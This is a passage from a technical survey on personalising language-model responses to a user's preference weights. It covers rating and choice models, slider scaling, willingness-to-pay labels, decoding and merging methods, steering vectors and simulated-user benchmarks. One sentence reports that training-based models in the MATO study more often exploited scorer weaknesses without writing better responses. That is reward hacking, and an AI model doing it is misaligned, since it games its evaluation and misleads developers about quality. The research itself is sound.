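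This works because the system compares the user's answers with each other. A user who gives 1 for brevity and 0.1 for formality probably cares far more about brevity, whatever the range. But if a user never moves the slider past 0.2, slider answers alone can't show whether they have mild preferences or use the slider cautiously, because doubling all the weights and the range leaves every expected position unchanged. Difference sliders can therefore reveal the ratios between the weights quickly, but they leave the overall size of the weights as uncertain as choices do.

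### Rating sliders need an offset too

A rating concerns a single response, so the model needs a starting point as well as a scale:

rating = offset + spread × reward + noise

The offset is the rating the user gives to a response with a reward of 0, and the spread is the number of points they add for each unit of reward. A generous rater has a high offset, and someone whose ratings all fall between 60 and 80 has a small spread. *Consolidated Dataset and Metrics for High-Dynamic-Range Image Quality* (2020) uses such a linear model for image ratings, with separate parameters for each dataset because the rating procedures differ. Personalisation needs separate parameters for each person.

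Suppose the offset is 50, the spread is 10 and the noise is 12 points, and the user rates a brief, formal response 74. A's expected rating is 70 and C's is 90, so the rating favours A over C by 2.3 to 1. But if C is a stricter rater with an offset of 30, C's expected rating is also 70, and the system can't use the rating to distinguish A from C.

A second rating helps because subtracting one rating from the other cancels the offset. Say the user gives 72 to an equally brief but informal response. The model predicts no difference between the two ratings for A and a difference of 20 points for C, so the actual difference of 2 points favours A by about 1.7 to 1. The difference is noisier than a single rating, with a standard deviation of 17 points instead of 12, because it contains the errors of both ratings. Two ratings provide roughly the same information as one difference-slider answer, but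 with an unknown spread instead of an unknown range.

If the user always shifts their ratings by the same offset, the ratings can also show things that choices can't, such as how a poem ranks against an email or whether both responses in a pair are poor. The system still has to assume something about the offset, because a user who rates everything at 90 may like every response or may just be polite.

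A common way to remove differences in scale use is within-user standardisation, which subtracts the person's mean rating and divides by their standard deviation, but this discards real information. If one person rates three responses at 80, 85 and 90, and another rates them at 20, 50 and 80, both sets of ratings become −1, 0 and 1. If the first person likes all three about equally and the second has strong opinions, standardisation has erased that difference. It has also erased the fact that the first person was happy with every response. The result also depends on which responses a person saw, because the best of three poor responses can get the same +1 as the best of three excellent ones.

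With few ratings, the standard deviation is a rough estimate. For normally distributed ratings, its typical error is about 46% with three ratings and 16% with twenty. Like the size of the weights, this error doesn't change the order of one user's responses, but it matters when a system pools ratings from many people. A more cautious method is to treat the offset and spread as unknowns, give them a prior based on earlier users, and estimate them together with the weights. The estimates for a new user then start at typical values and gradually adjust to that user's ratings.

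*A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) warns that the same participant can use a scale differently when repeating an experiment on another day. Estimating a new offset for each session would deal with this, but would leave fewer ratings for each estimate.

The linear formula also assumes that a ten-point difference means the same thing everywhere on the slider. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) drops this assumption in a model of how people rate the gaits of a robotic exoskeleton. They try each gait and label it with a category such as "bad", "neutral" or "good". The model places thresholds along the reward scale, and the label depends on which two thresholds the gait's reward plus noise falls between. The thresholds can be unevenly spaced, so going from "neutral" to "good" can require a bigger improvement than going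 from "bad" to "neutral". Using this model with a 100-point slider would require either grouping the points into a few categories or estimating 99 thresholds.

### Using ratings and choices together

If the same reward lies behind both kinds of answer, the system can multiply their probabilities:

L(w, offset, spread) = product over choices of σ(y w·d) × product over ratings of P(rating given w, offset and spread)

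Bıyık uses this form with category labels instead of numerical ratings and gives the choices and labels separate noise levels. The choices help order gaits that have the same label, and the labels show which gaits to avoid. In the example, the two choices left A and C tied at 45%. Adding the ratings of 74 and 72 raises A to 58% and lowers C to 34%.

The two noise levels determine how much each kind of answer counts. If the system assumes that ratings are more precise than they are, a handful of ratings can outweigh many careful choices. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) ranks language models from judges' scores and comparisons, with a severity parameter for each judge. It also adds an explicit weight, raising the comparison part of the likelihood to the power ω and the score part to the power 1 − ω. Its experiments use ω = 0.5, so each answer counts as half an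 answer. That may be a sensible precaution if the model leaves out some errors, but it discards information if the noise levels are right.

*The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) combines numerical ratings with comparisons in a model where each score is a weighted sum of features, as it is here with the user's weights. In *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, Goldberger and Rudi (2026) study when to ask for a rating and when to ask for a comparison. They want to find the best few items in a large pool, such as job applicants or language models, using a limited number of thumbs-up ratings and pairwise comparisons. They treat a thumbs-up as a win against a hidden threshold, and let ratings and comparisons differ in precision.

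They argue that ratings are more useful early on and comparisons later. A hundred items form 4,950 pairs, so early comparisons are often between two poor items. A few ratings show roughly which items are good, and comparisons can then rank the best ones. Similarly, a tutoring program with many styles could have the student rate each style once and then compare the three highest-rated.

Goldberger and Rudi also report that they initially made the mistake of valuing any reduction in uncertainty when selecting questions. A rating reduces uncertainty about each item because it gives information about the average quality of all the items, but raising every item by the same amount doesn't change which are best. Such a selection rule therefore favours ratings for a reason that is irrelevant to the decision. A personalisation system could make the same mistake by using questions to learn how generously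 the user rates. Wilde and colleagues' information-gain rule counts what an answer reveals about slider use in the same way as what it reveals about the weights. Learning about slider use helps the system interpret later answers, but it is of little use at the end of a session.

Combining the two formats still leaves the size of the rewards undetermined, so Goldberger and Rudi also fix it by convention. They set the other parameters from three quantities: how often a comparison of two random items is correct, how often a rating is correct, and how often an item gets a thumbs-up. Only the last is directly visible in the data.

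### A theorem about what order leaves out

In the methods so far, sliders help a system find the weights sooner. Whitfill and Slocum argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (August 2025) that for one purpose, ordinal data, which shows only which response is better, will never be enough. Cardinal data also shows how much better it is.

They give an example with three prompts. Model B gives the better response to two of them, through small improvements worth 0.2 each. Model A gives the better response to the third by correcting a critical medical error, which is worth 100. B is better by two to one if we count wins, even though A is far better when we add up the values.

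They prove that no method that sees only which response is better for each prompt can always select the preferred model. The proof uses only two models and two prompts. Model 1 has the better response to the first prompt, and model 2 to the second. Two developers agree on both judgments, but one cares more about the first prompt and prefers model 1, while the other cares more about the second and prefers model 2. Their ordinal data is identical, so any such method must select the same model for both, which is the wrong model for one of them. Two users of a personalised assistant could be in the same position.

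The theorem is correct, and it is a strong argument against counting wins from unrelated pairs, but a weaker one against choices in general. It treats the answer for each pair as fixed, so it doesn't cover noisy choices, whose frequencies reveal the size of the gap between two responses. Whitfill and Slocum reply that nearly everyone will reject both a spelling mistake and dangerous medical advice, which makes the two frequencies almost equal, and that preference datasets usually contain only one judgment per pair. Both points are fair, but the theorem also allows preferences on one prompt to be unrelated to preferences on another. A system that assumes one set of weights across prompts can learn the trade-off between accuracy and spelling from a suitable pair, such as an accurate response with spelling mistakes and a polished one with a medical error. A user could also choose between two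 whole sets of responses.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

To get cardinal data, Whitfill and Slocum asked labellers for their willingness to pay, meaning the most they would spend to get the better response instead of the worse one. This works like a difference slider marked in dollars with no upper limit. Their method fits rewards by least squares, so that the difference between two responses' rewards is as close as possible to the stated amount. They prove that, given amounts for every pair of responses to every prompt, this method selects the preferred model.

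Five labellers made more than 25,000 judgments on responses from two public datasets. They reported that stating an amount took 6–10% longer than just choosing. In one example, a labeller gave 6.34 for replacing a spreadsheet error message with a real answer about data structures. In another, the value was 0.13 for a slightly more formal and informative explanation of "nuclear family". These examples suggest people can at least tell large improvements from small ones.

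The assumptions behind the amounts deserve some scrutiny:

- **Nobody paid.** The researchers cite work in experimental economics to argue that stated and paid amounts don't differ greatly, but they didn't test this for model responses. If people exaggerate every amount by the same factor, rescaling removes the exaggeration. If they exaggerate mainly on serious topics such as medicine, it doesn't.
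- **Every dollar has to be worth the same.** The proof requires one $5 improvement to be worth as much as five $1 improvements. This is plausible for small sums. It is doubtful for an error that could endanger someone's health, where the amount also depends on what the person can afford.
- **Five people are few.** Each item in the training data had only one labeller. On a small set that several of them judged, agreement was about 67%. The researchers don't report asking the same labeller twice, so we don't know whether a person's amounts stay the same.
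- **The unit varied.** Some labellers' amounts were in money, while others were multiples of a reference improvement worth 1. To make labellers comparable, the researchers propose dividing by each one's standard deviation, which has the same cost as standardising ratings.

Whitfill and Slocum then tested whether the amounts contain information that choices lack. They trained one model on the amounts and another on the choices. For the choices they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model without a separate reward model. Each trained model implies a reward for every response, so they could compare the difference between two responses' implied rewards with the stated amount. On held-out pairs, the squared error was 55.92% smaller for the model trained on amounts.

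This comparison is somewhat unfair to the model trained on choices. The other model learned to minimise the same error that the test measures, while the choice-based model learned rewards whose units come from the odds of a choice. The researchers rescaled the amounts to match the spread of rewards from Bradley-Terry models, which helps but isn't enough. Suppose both models' predictions have the same correlation ρ with the amounts, and the choice-based gaps are as spread out as the amounts. The squared error of the choice-based gaps is then proportional to 2 − 2ρ. Training on squared error shrinks uncertain predictions toward zero, which lowers the error to 1 − ρ² on the same scale. When ρ is 0.3, the error is 35% lower, even though the predictions contain no more information about what people value.

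Under perfect matching, this effect can't exceed 50%, so a reduction of 55.92% suggests that the sliders add some information. But if the choice-based gaps were only moderately more spread out than the amounts, scale alone could explain the whole reduction. A fairer test would first multiply the choice-based gaps by the single number that fits best, or compare correlations. It would also include the error from predicting a gap of zero for every pair.

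They also find that the amounts are more sharply peaked than a logistic distribution and count this as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model, but this argument is weaker. The model uses the logistic curve to describe errors in judging a single pair. It makes no assumption about how gaps vary across pairs, which depends on the responses in the dataset.

### Did the amounts lead to better models?

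The experiment closest to personalisation used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts. Labellers gave a choice and an amount for each prompt, and also said which model they preferred overall. Across 401 cases, the method that used amounts selected a model the labeller liked at least as much as the other 90% of the time, compared with 83% for the method that used choices. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases, and in those the figures were 92% and 33%. This directly supports the argument from the theorem. However, the researchers piloted several designs and expanded the one that looked promising, and labellers who had just given three amounts may simply have added them up to decide which model they preferred overall.

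In a simulation, training on exact reward gaps gave a 50% higher average reward than training on choices. The same reward model supplied the gaps without human error and scored the results, so the gain shows the value of perfect cardinal data.

With the real amounts, the gains were smaller and more mixed. For the first four rows below, Whitfill and Slocum counted how often each trained model's implied reward was higher for the response the labeller preferred.

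| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Both models score close to chance on the full set. Training on amounts helped on pairs where the labeller saw a large difference, as intended. The increase of about 55% in Arena-Hard wins compares two small numbers. The results also depend on the penalty strength β, which is 0.1 in the table. At 0.01, the model trained on amounts reached 65% on all pairs and the model trained on choices reached 50%. At 0.25, both fell to 34%, well below chance.

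The style row matters most for personalisation, and there choices did better by 11 points. A method that concentrates on the most serious individual errors gives less weight to learning that a user likes short sentences. Yet that preference applies to every response, so its total value to the user may be large even if it matters little in any one of them.

### The case for choices

Choices still have advantages over more detailed answers. The 2017 guide to comparison experiments describes choices as easier and faster for participants, and cites evidence that they detect smaller differences with less measurement error than ratings. They don't require a shared scale, so a generous rater and a strict one give the same answer if they prefer the same response. Goldberger and Rudi note that ratings are inefficient at separating items of similar quality, which a system often has to do once it has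 ruled out the bad options.

The evidence on effort is more mixed. Goldberger and Rudi cite a study in which ratings were cheaper and easier than comparisons. A rating requires reading one response instead of two, so it may be quicker than a choice for long texts. A difference slider saves no reading, because the user has to compare both responses and also decide how far to move the slider. In Wilde and colleagues' user studies, the slider led to better predictions than choices, but participants found it harder to use. If a slider answer takes 10% longer than a choice, as the upper figure from Whitfill and Slocum's labellers suggests, a user can give about 18 slider answers in the time 20 choices take. Even a modest gain in information per answer would make up for that difference.

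A system can also use just the side of the middle on which the user stops, which is already a choice and can be used before the system knows anything about the user's range. With a wide prior over ranges, Bayes' rule gives the distance from the middle little influence at first and more as the user's other answers show how they use the scale. If the designer instead fixes one range for everyone, the system will treat C's cautious 0.1 as 26-to-1 evidence for A, when the correct figure is 1.8 to 1.

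## How a preference setting changes the model's responses

Once a system has a user's weights or a slider position, it has to use those numbers to change the model's responses. Most methods fix the weights and look for responses that score well on the same weighted reward that the system fitted to the user's choices. The methods differ in how they find those responses, what developers have to train first and how much computing each user requires.

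### Picking the best of n candidates

The simplest method is to have the model write n responses, score each one on every attribute and show the one with the highest weighted reward. Suppose a slider s sets the weight on brevity and leaves 1 − s for helpfulness:

reward = (1 − s) × helpfulness + s × brevity

| Response | Helpfulness | Brevity | Reward | Wins when s is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.7s | below 1/3 |
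| Medium | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 − 0.1s | between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| Short | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 + 0.5s | above 1/2 |

As the user drags the slider from 0 to 1, the response changes only at 1/3 and at 1/2. A user who stops at 0.9 gets the same text as one who stops at 0.6, so their positions are poor evidence that the first user cares more about brevity.

Now suppose the brevity scorer doubles all its scores, to 0.4, 1.2 and 1.8. The slider positions at which the response changes are now 0.2 and 1/3. A user with the slider at 0.4 used to get the medium response and now gets the short one, although neither the responses nor the user's tastes have changed. A slider position therefore has no fixed meaning until the rewards are on a common scale.

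Standardising each attribute across the candidates, as systems often do with a user's ratings, can provide a common scale. In the example, the changes then come at 0.41 and 0.58, whether or not the brevity scores are doubled. However, the scale depends on the candidates. If all three responses have nearly the same length, standardising magnifies trivial differences in length until they count as much as large differences in helpfulness. Estimating one scale from many prompts avoids this, but then the slider has little effect on prompts where the candidates hardly differ.

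A weighted sum can also prevent a reasonable compromise from ever being chosen. If the medium response scored (0.6, 0.55) instead, it would still be briefer than the long one and more helpful than the short one, but it would not have the highest total at any value of s. It would score higher than the long response only when s is above 0.46, and higher than the short one only when s is below 0.36.

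Picking from candidates requires a scorer for each attribute but no training of the language model, and the system stores only the weights for each user. However, the model has to write n candidates for every response. The method is also limited to what the model would write anyway. If 5% of its responses to a prompt are short enough for the user, 16 candidates include at least one of them only 56% of the time. *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) mentions UserAlign, a 2025 method that uses the user's own comparisons to select from the candidates.

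### Reweighting tokens during decoding

A system can instead apply the weights while the model is writing. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) gives the distribution to aim for when the reward is a weighted sum and the usual penalty for moving away from the original model has strength β:

P(response) ∝ P₀(response) × exp(reward / β)

P₀ is a response's probability under the original model. If the three responses in the example are equally likely under P₀ and β is 0.1, the short response has a probability of 25% with the slider at 0.4, 60% at 0.6 and 91% at 0.9. The upper half of the slider now has an effect, but the user sees it only as a change in how often short responses appear.

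No system can calculate this for every possible response. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, get around the problem with one model tuned for each attribute. Ideally, each tuned model's probabilities are proportional to P₀ × exp(its own reward / β). Raising each to the power of its weight and multiplying them gives exactly the distribution above, provided that the weights add up to 1. Shi and colleagues apply this rule to one token at a time:

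P(next token) ∝ P₁(next token)^w₁ × P₂(next token)^w₂ × …

Suppose the model tuned for helpfulness starts a response with "First" 80% of the time and "Briefly" 20% of the time, while the model tuned for brevity starts with "First" 10% of the time and "Briefly" 90%. Combining the models with equal weights gives "Briefly" a 60% probability. Shi and colleagues always take the most likely token, so the first word switches to "Briefly" when s, the weight on brevity, passes 0.39. A response has hundreds of points where a word can switch like this, so the slider is more gradual than picking from three candidates, although changing one word near the start can change everything after it.

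The formula is exact for whole responses and approximate for single tokens. It also has another form of the scale problem, because if developers halve the penalty when training the brevity model, its reward counts double, as it would if they doubled the brevity scores.

When the weights don't add up to 1, the same algebra gives the original model's probability an exponent of 1 minus the sum of the weights. Doubling all of a user's weights moves the output further from the original model. The user's pairwise choices don't determine the overall size of the weights, so the designer has to decide how strong the personalisation should be.

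With equal weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, this method achieved 12.8% more reward than merging the models' parameters. It did worse than separate training for each set of weights when balancing harmlessness against humour. A new user needs only new weights, but all the tuned models must be in memory and run for every token. Using low-rank adapters, which are small add-on modules that change a shared model, reduces the memory needed.

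*T-POP* removes the need for a tuned model per attribute. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *T-POP*, leave the language model unchanged and train a small reward network for each user, which they update after every pairwise choice. At each step, the system takes the k most likely tokens and picks the one with the highest score:

score(token) = P₀(token) + ω × r(text so far, with the token added)

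Here r is the user's estimated reward, and ω sets the strength of personalisation. The system needs no training before the user arrives, but it must store a network for each user and score up to k continuations for every token it writes.

Because the reward is added to the probability, a token whose probability falls from 0.01 to 0.001 loses only 0.009 from its score, and a small reward can make up for this tenfold drop. If the probability were multiplied by an exponential of the reward instead, the reward would have to rise by 2.3β to offset the same drop. Limiting the choice to the k most likely tokens is therefore important for keeping the text fluent.

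### Merging the parameters of several models

Before these methods, the standard approach was to train a separate model on the weighted reward for every set of weights. If the weights vary in steps of 0.1, that takes 11 models for two attributes and 1,001 for five.

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed training just one model per reward and averaging their parameters:

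θ = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + … + λₙθₙ

Each θᵢ is the full list of parameters of the model trained on reward i, and the λs are non-negative and add to 1. All the models start from the same pretrained model. The developer can set the λs equal to the user's weights, or try several mixtures on sample prompts and keep the one with the highest reward for that user. The merged model takes the same amount of compute to run as an ordinary one.

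A network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, so it isn't obvious that averaging parameters should work. Rame and colleagues adopt the working hypothesis that a merged model scores at least as well on each reward as the weighted average of the scores of the models merged into it. They argue that the shared starting point keeps the models close enough for this to hold, and report that it fails for networks trained from scratch. In their tests, merging gave slightly worse trade-offs than separate training when summarizing Reuters news, and slightly better ones when summarizing Reddit posts.

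Shi and colleagues prove that, under the commonly used penalty, the best model for a set of preference weights may not be any mixture of the trained models. Merging also takes more storage or computation when there are many users, because users with different weights need different parameters. The system has to either store a merged copy for each setting or mix the parameters again when a user returns.

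### Training one model to accept the weights

Developers can also train a single model on many different weights, so that it learns to respond to them. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, write the weights at the start of the prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." During training, they draw a set of weights, have the model respond to a prompt that includes them, and reward the response by the same weighted sum. *One Model for All* (2026) also aims to cover many users' trade-offs with one training run. Adapting the model to a new user then takes only a line of text in the prompt.

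The range of trade-offs a model can produce depends on the weights used in training. Lee and colleagues found that training with mostly balanced weights was enough for harmlessness against helpfulness. For humour against helpfulness, the same training produced a much smaller range, and training with weights near the extremes restored it. Their method shifts training toward the weights on which the model currently performs worst. It took 8.95 GPU hours, less than half as many as any alternative they compared and about a tenth as many as training a separate model for each set of weights.

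Writing the weights into an ordinary model's prompt takes even less computation, but *MATO* (2026) reports that this personalises responses strongly while spreading the trade-offs poorly. Training-based methods spread them more evenly but scored lower overall, and their models more often exploited weaknesses in the scorer without writing a better response. *MATO* combines predictions during decoding and adjusts the weights as the response develops.

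Karouzos and Aletras put the weights into the model's parameters instead of its prompt. Their method, LambdaMix, adds one low-rank adapter per objective to a frozen model:

W(λ) = W₀ + (α/r) × (λ₁B₁A₁ + λ₂B₂A₂ + …)

W₀ is one of the model's original parameter matrices, BᵢAᵢ is the change made by adapter i, and α/r is a fixed scaling factor. This method resembles merging, except that the adapters are trained together under many different mixtures, so training covers intermediate settings that merging does not train on.

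LambdaMix was tested at 11 settings of helpfulness against harmlessness on Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with about 9 billion parameters. Between the highest and lowest settings, average helpfulness differed by 1.93 points and harmlessness by 1.98. When the weights were written in the prompt instead, the differences were only 0.30 and 0.38. Raising an objective's weight by one step lowered that objective's score in 1 of 20 cases with LambdaMix and in 5 of 20 with the prompt. Standardising each reward before weighting it improved the range of trade-offs on all four models tested.

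These results seem to conflict with Lee and colleagues' conclusion that a single model with weights in its prompt can cover the trade-offs. Karouzos and Aletras tested a prompt method that did not include Lee and colleagues' way of choosing the prompt weights used in training, so poorly chosen weights may explain some of the difference. Nobody has compared the two methods directly. Both studies measure success with automatic scorers, and users may or may not notice a two-point difference in score.

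Even with LambdaMix, equal slider steps have unequal effects. Moving the weight on helpfulness from 0.4 to 0.5 raised helpfulness by 0.085 points, less than half the average of about 0.19 per step over the whole range.

### Adding a vector to the model's internal state

While a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The control slider that Bo and colleagues built works on these numbers directly:

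h ← h + d × v

In this formula, h stands for the activations at one layer, v is a steering vector for a dimension such as cost, and d is the strength set by the slider. To find v, the researchers had GPT-4o write 50 to 80 example responses for each end of the dimension. They ran the examples through the model, trained a logistic regression at each layer to tell the two sets apart, and used its coefficients as the vector. They then steered only the 16 to 32 layers where the regression was most accurate.

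The system uses the same vector for every user, so it stores only one number per user for each dimension. The extra computation is a small addition at each steered layer. The method requires access to the model's activations, so Bo and colleagues could test only open models.

They used five of these, with 1.6 to 9 billion parameters, and five dimensions:

- **Cost:** budget to luxury
- **Ambiance:** touristy to hipster
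- **Age:** for children to for adults
- **Time:** evening to morning
- **Cuisine:** Asian to American

The models answered 30 real questions about topics such as travel, recipes and gifts, with the preference set at strengths from −30 to 30. The researchers converted each response into a numerical representation of its meaning. They measured the effect as the response's similarity to Yelp reviews from the positive end of the dimension minus its similarity to reviews from the negative end.

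Strong steering can also make the text worse, so they calculated a second measure:

(effect at strength d − effect at 0) / (perplexity at d / perplexity at 0)

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, and it tends to rise when the text becomes garbled. If steering adds 0.2 to the effect but doubles the perplexity, this measure is 0.1.

The adjusted effect rose almost linearly with the strength within a certain range, outside which the quality of the text declined. The range was about −10 to 10 for StableLM 2 1.6B and Qwen2.5 7B, and about −30 to 30 for Mistral 7B and two Gemma 2 models. A slider labelled −100 to 100 therefore has to be scaled separately for each model. If 100 stands for a strength of 30, a setting of 40 means 12, which is well within the range for Mistral but outside it for Qwen. The middle of the slider is also not neutral, because the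 models' suggestions were already close to the touristy end of ambiance and the adult end of age without steering.

The researchers repeated the test with a prompt such as "I am a night owl" added to each question. Prompts toward the positive end of a dimension mostly raised the effect at every strength, and prompts toward the negative end mostly lowered it. The time dimension was very sensitive to these prompts. For cost, the shift was statistically significant only in Gemma 2 9B. The researchers chose that model for their user study so that participants could influence the chatbot with words as well as the slider. Because the test used only 30 questions, the lack of a significant shift in the other models is weak evidence that prompts had no effect on them.

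In one example, a model steered toward luxury recommended a "safari-style tent with a large canopy" for a family camping trip. When the prompt included a request for something cheap, the same model recommended a spacious four-person dome tent with a waterproof cover. The setting still had some influence, but the prompt moved the recommendation toward a cheaper tent.

These experiments show that the slider can move the text in the intended direction, but similarity to reviews is a limited measure of whether the advice fits the user. A response can sound more luxurious while still recommending the same things. Steering can also make a response false. When the researchers steered Mistral toward American food and adults, it recommended The Slanted Door in San Francisco for its "contemporary American dishes", although the restaurant is known for Vietnamese food. That mistake would raise the measured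 effect and probably wouldn't show up in perplexity.

### What each method costs

| Method | What developers train first | What the system keeps per user | Extra work per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of n | A scorer for each attribute | Weights | Writing and scoring n responses |
| Combining token predictions | A model or adapter for each attribute | Weights | Running every model for every token |
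| *T-POP* | Nothing | A small reward network | Scoring up to k continuations per token |
| Merging parameters | A model or adapter for each attribute | Weights or a merged copy | None after merging |
| Weights in the prompt | One model, with many weights | Weights | A slightly longer prompt |
| LambdaMix | Adapters for all objectives together | Weights | Mixing the adapters |
| Steering vectors | A vector for each dimension | Slider settings | An addition at some layers |

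Except for steering vectors, the methods that need the least compute per user need more training beforehand. Steering vectors need little compute at either stage, but they include no check of whether the response has improved for the user, whereas best of n at least scores the finished text.

### When one slider changes several attributes

Attributes are entangled when moving one slider also changes something the user didn't mean to change. For example, a user who asks for a shorter response may get one that is also more formal.

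With any of the methods, changing one preference can also change a trait the user didn't adjust. In the three-response example, suppose the short response is also the most formal. Moving the slider from 0.4 to 0.6 then makes the output more formal, because formality isn't in the reward. Adding it to the reward helps only if one of the candidates is both short and informal. If the weights must add up to 1, raising one also lowers the others. For a user with weights of 0.5 for helpfulness, 0.3 for brevity and 0.2 for formality, raising brevity to 0.6 lowers the other two to about 0.29 and 0.11.

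Changing one preference setting can affect another partly because their steering vectors overlap. Suppose the brevity and formality vectors both have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.4. Adding 10 times the brevity vector then also moves the activations 4 units along the formality vector. Subtracting 0.4 times the formality vector from the brevity vector removes this overlap.

Bo and colleagues reduced the overlap by choosing dimensions carefully. In most experiments, they steered one dimension at a time. For a test with two, they picked cuisine and age because those vectors overlapped least. Each slider controlled its own effect, and the range shrank slightly only when both settings were large. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about a pair such as cost and age, since expensive restaurants are less likely to be suitable for children. The cuisine slider also trades Asian food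 against American food by design, so a user who likes both cannot use it to request more of both.

Removing the overlap between vectors isn't enough, as a 2026 writing tool suggests. Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *DimSteer*, have a model write 30 responses to the user's prompt and find up to three directions in which the activations vary most. A second model names each direction, and the user gets a slider for it:

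h ← h + |h| × (α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …)

The αs are the slider settings, which range from −1.5 to 1.5. The change is scaled by |h|, the size of the activations, so a given setting always adds a change of the same size relative to the activations. The directions come from principal component analysis, so they are perpendicular to each other. But 16 participants gave a median rating of 4.5 out of 7 for whether the sliders "changed only what their labels described", which is not reliably above the midpoint of 4 (p = 0.074).

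The layers after the steered one are not linear, so perpendicular changes can still affect the same words. A label of one or two words may also describe only part of what a direction does. For a prompt about a thunderstorm, two of the perpendicular sliders were labeled "Vividness" and "Sensory", which most readers would struggle to tell apart. Mallavarapu and Gu mention sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into more specific features, as a possible remedy. These usually require separate training, and someone then has to choose which features matter for the task.

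*DimSteer* mostly helps users notice and undo side effects. Each slider shows sample text from both ends, a comparison view marks the words that changed, and a reset button restores the original draft. Users can also create a slider by naming a missing attribute. Thirteen of the 16 participants used the comparison view and five created a slider. Checking for side effects takes time because each new slider setting took about 15 seconds to produce a draft. If a user sees an unwanted change and moves the slider back, its final position reflects a compromise between the labelled attribute and the side effects. A system that treats this position as a preference for the labelled attribute alone will underestimate how much the user wanted that attribute.

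## Tests with simulated users

Researchers can measure how accurately a system estimates a simulated user's weights because they set the true weights themselves. With a real user, they can check whether the system predicts the next choice, but they can't observe the true weights to compare with its estimate. For example, if a simulated user's weights on harmlessness, helpfulness and humour are (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and the system estimates (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), the distance between the two is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14.

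Simulation also makes it easier to compare methods, because a person who has made 24 choices for one method can't forget them before starting the next. Puech and colleagues gave every method the same simulated students, questions and random draws, so two methods that showed the same pair in the same order got the same choice. Building their three test groups took about 6 million sampled choices, far more than people could make in a study.

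### Two kinds of simulated user

The simpler kind of simulated user makes choices using the same formula that the system fits. The researchers give the user a set of weights, calculate the difference in reward between the two responses in each pair, and draw a choice with the Bradley-Terry probability. A method that fails with such users is unlikely to work with real ones, but success shows only that the method works when its own assumptions hold.

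The other kind of simulated user is a language model that receives a written description of a person and picks the response that person would prefer. Researchers don't set its preference weights, so they have to infer its rewards from its choices before they can measure any error. The advantage is that it may react to things the system's features don't measure, such as a confusing analogy.

A language model can simulate only a person's preferences, or their side of the conversation too. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each PRISM participant's demographics, values and self-written chatbot instructions. In one condition, GPT-4o ranked the participant's existing conversations with four models. In the other, it held its own conversations with the models before ranking them. The second condition is closer to real use, but GPT-4o can then get the participant's questions wrong as well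 as their preferences.

### Recovering weights that the researchers set

Oh and colleagues tested AMPLe, which combines their modified update with their way of choosing pairs, on simulated users whose choices followed the formula. At one noise setting, these users picked the lower-reward response in about 10% of choices between assistant responses and 20% of choices between summaries. For summaries with four attributes (coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance), the estimate settled near the true weights within 20 choices when the user never made a mistake, and within 40 when the user was somewhat unreliable.

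Oh and colleagues also checked whether better estimates led to better responses. Responses based on AMPLe's estimates won 76% of comparisons against a version with random pairs, and 82–84% against two versions with the ordinary Bayesian update. With the ordinary update, choosing pairs carefully didn't help, apparently because the update drew inaccurate conclusions from users' answers. The resulting responses won only 48% of comparisons against those based on random pairs. However, AMPLe was compared only with variants of itself, and every simulated user had fixed weights on attributes that the system could already score. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences can shift with the situation.

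### A tutor that learns from earlier students

The tutoring benchmark by Puech and colleagues tests how much a system can gain from earlier users. Its sessions of 24 choices between two of the six teaching styles have no separate learning phase, so a poor answer counts against the system even if showing it was a good way to learn about the student. The measure is regret, which is the reward a student loses when the system doesn't show the best answer. It counts both answers on the screen:

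regret = 2 × best reward − reward of one answer − reward of the other

Suppose a student's rewards for the six possible answers to a question are 1.0, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. Showing the answers worth 0.9 and 0.5 gives a regret of 0.6, because they fall short of the best answer by 0.1 and 0.5. The two answers must differ in style, so even the best possible pair, worth 1.0 and 0.9, has a regret of 0.1. The remaining 0.5 is excess regret. A system's score is the percentage by which it reduces excess regret compared with showing random pairs.

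Their algorithm, CODuel, works like this:

1. A rater model reads the question and scores how well each style suits it. CODuel learns from completed sessions how to correct these scores, because the rater may recognise some needs better than others.
2. CODuel starts each student from a prior. For the first student, this is a broad normal distribution centred on zero. For later students, it is a mixture of that distribution and up to 16 groups found among earlier students. The broad part covers students unlike any seen so far, and it keeps at least 50% of the probability after 20 students and at least 6% after 300.
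3. For each possible pair, CODuel adds the regret it expects now to the regret it expects over the rest of the session, averaged over the student's two possible choices. It may therefore show a worse answer early on if the choice would reveal which group the student resembles.
4. After the choice, it updates the weights within each group by logistic regression and raises the probability of the groups that predicted the student's choices well.
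5. A separate learner follows the same student without using any information from earlier ones. CODuel uses the group-based estimate to pick pairs only if that estimate has predicted past students' choices better than the separate learner has. It also waits until at least eight students have finished.
6. At the end of the session, CODuel adds the student's choices to its records and fits the groups again.

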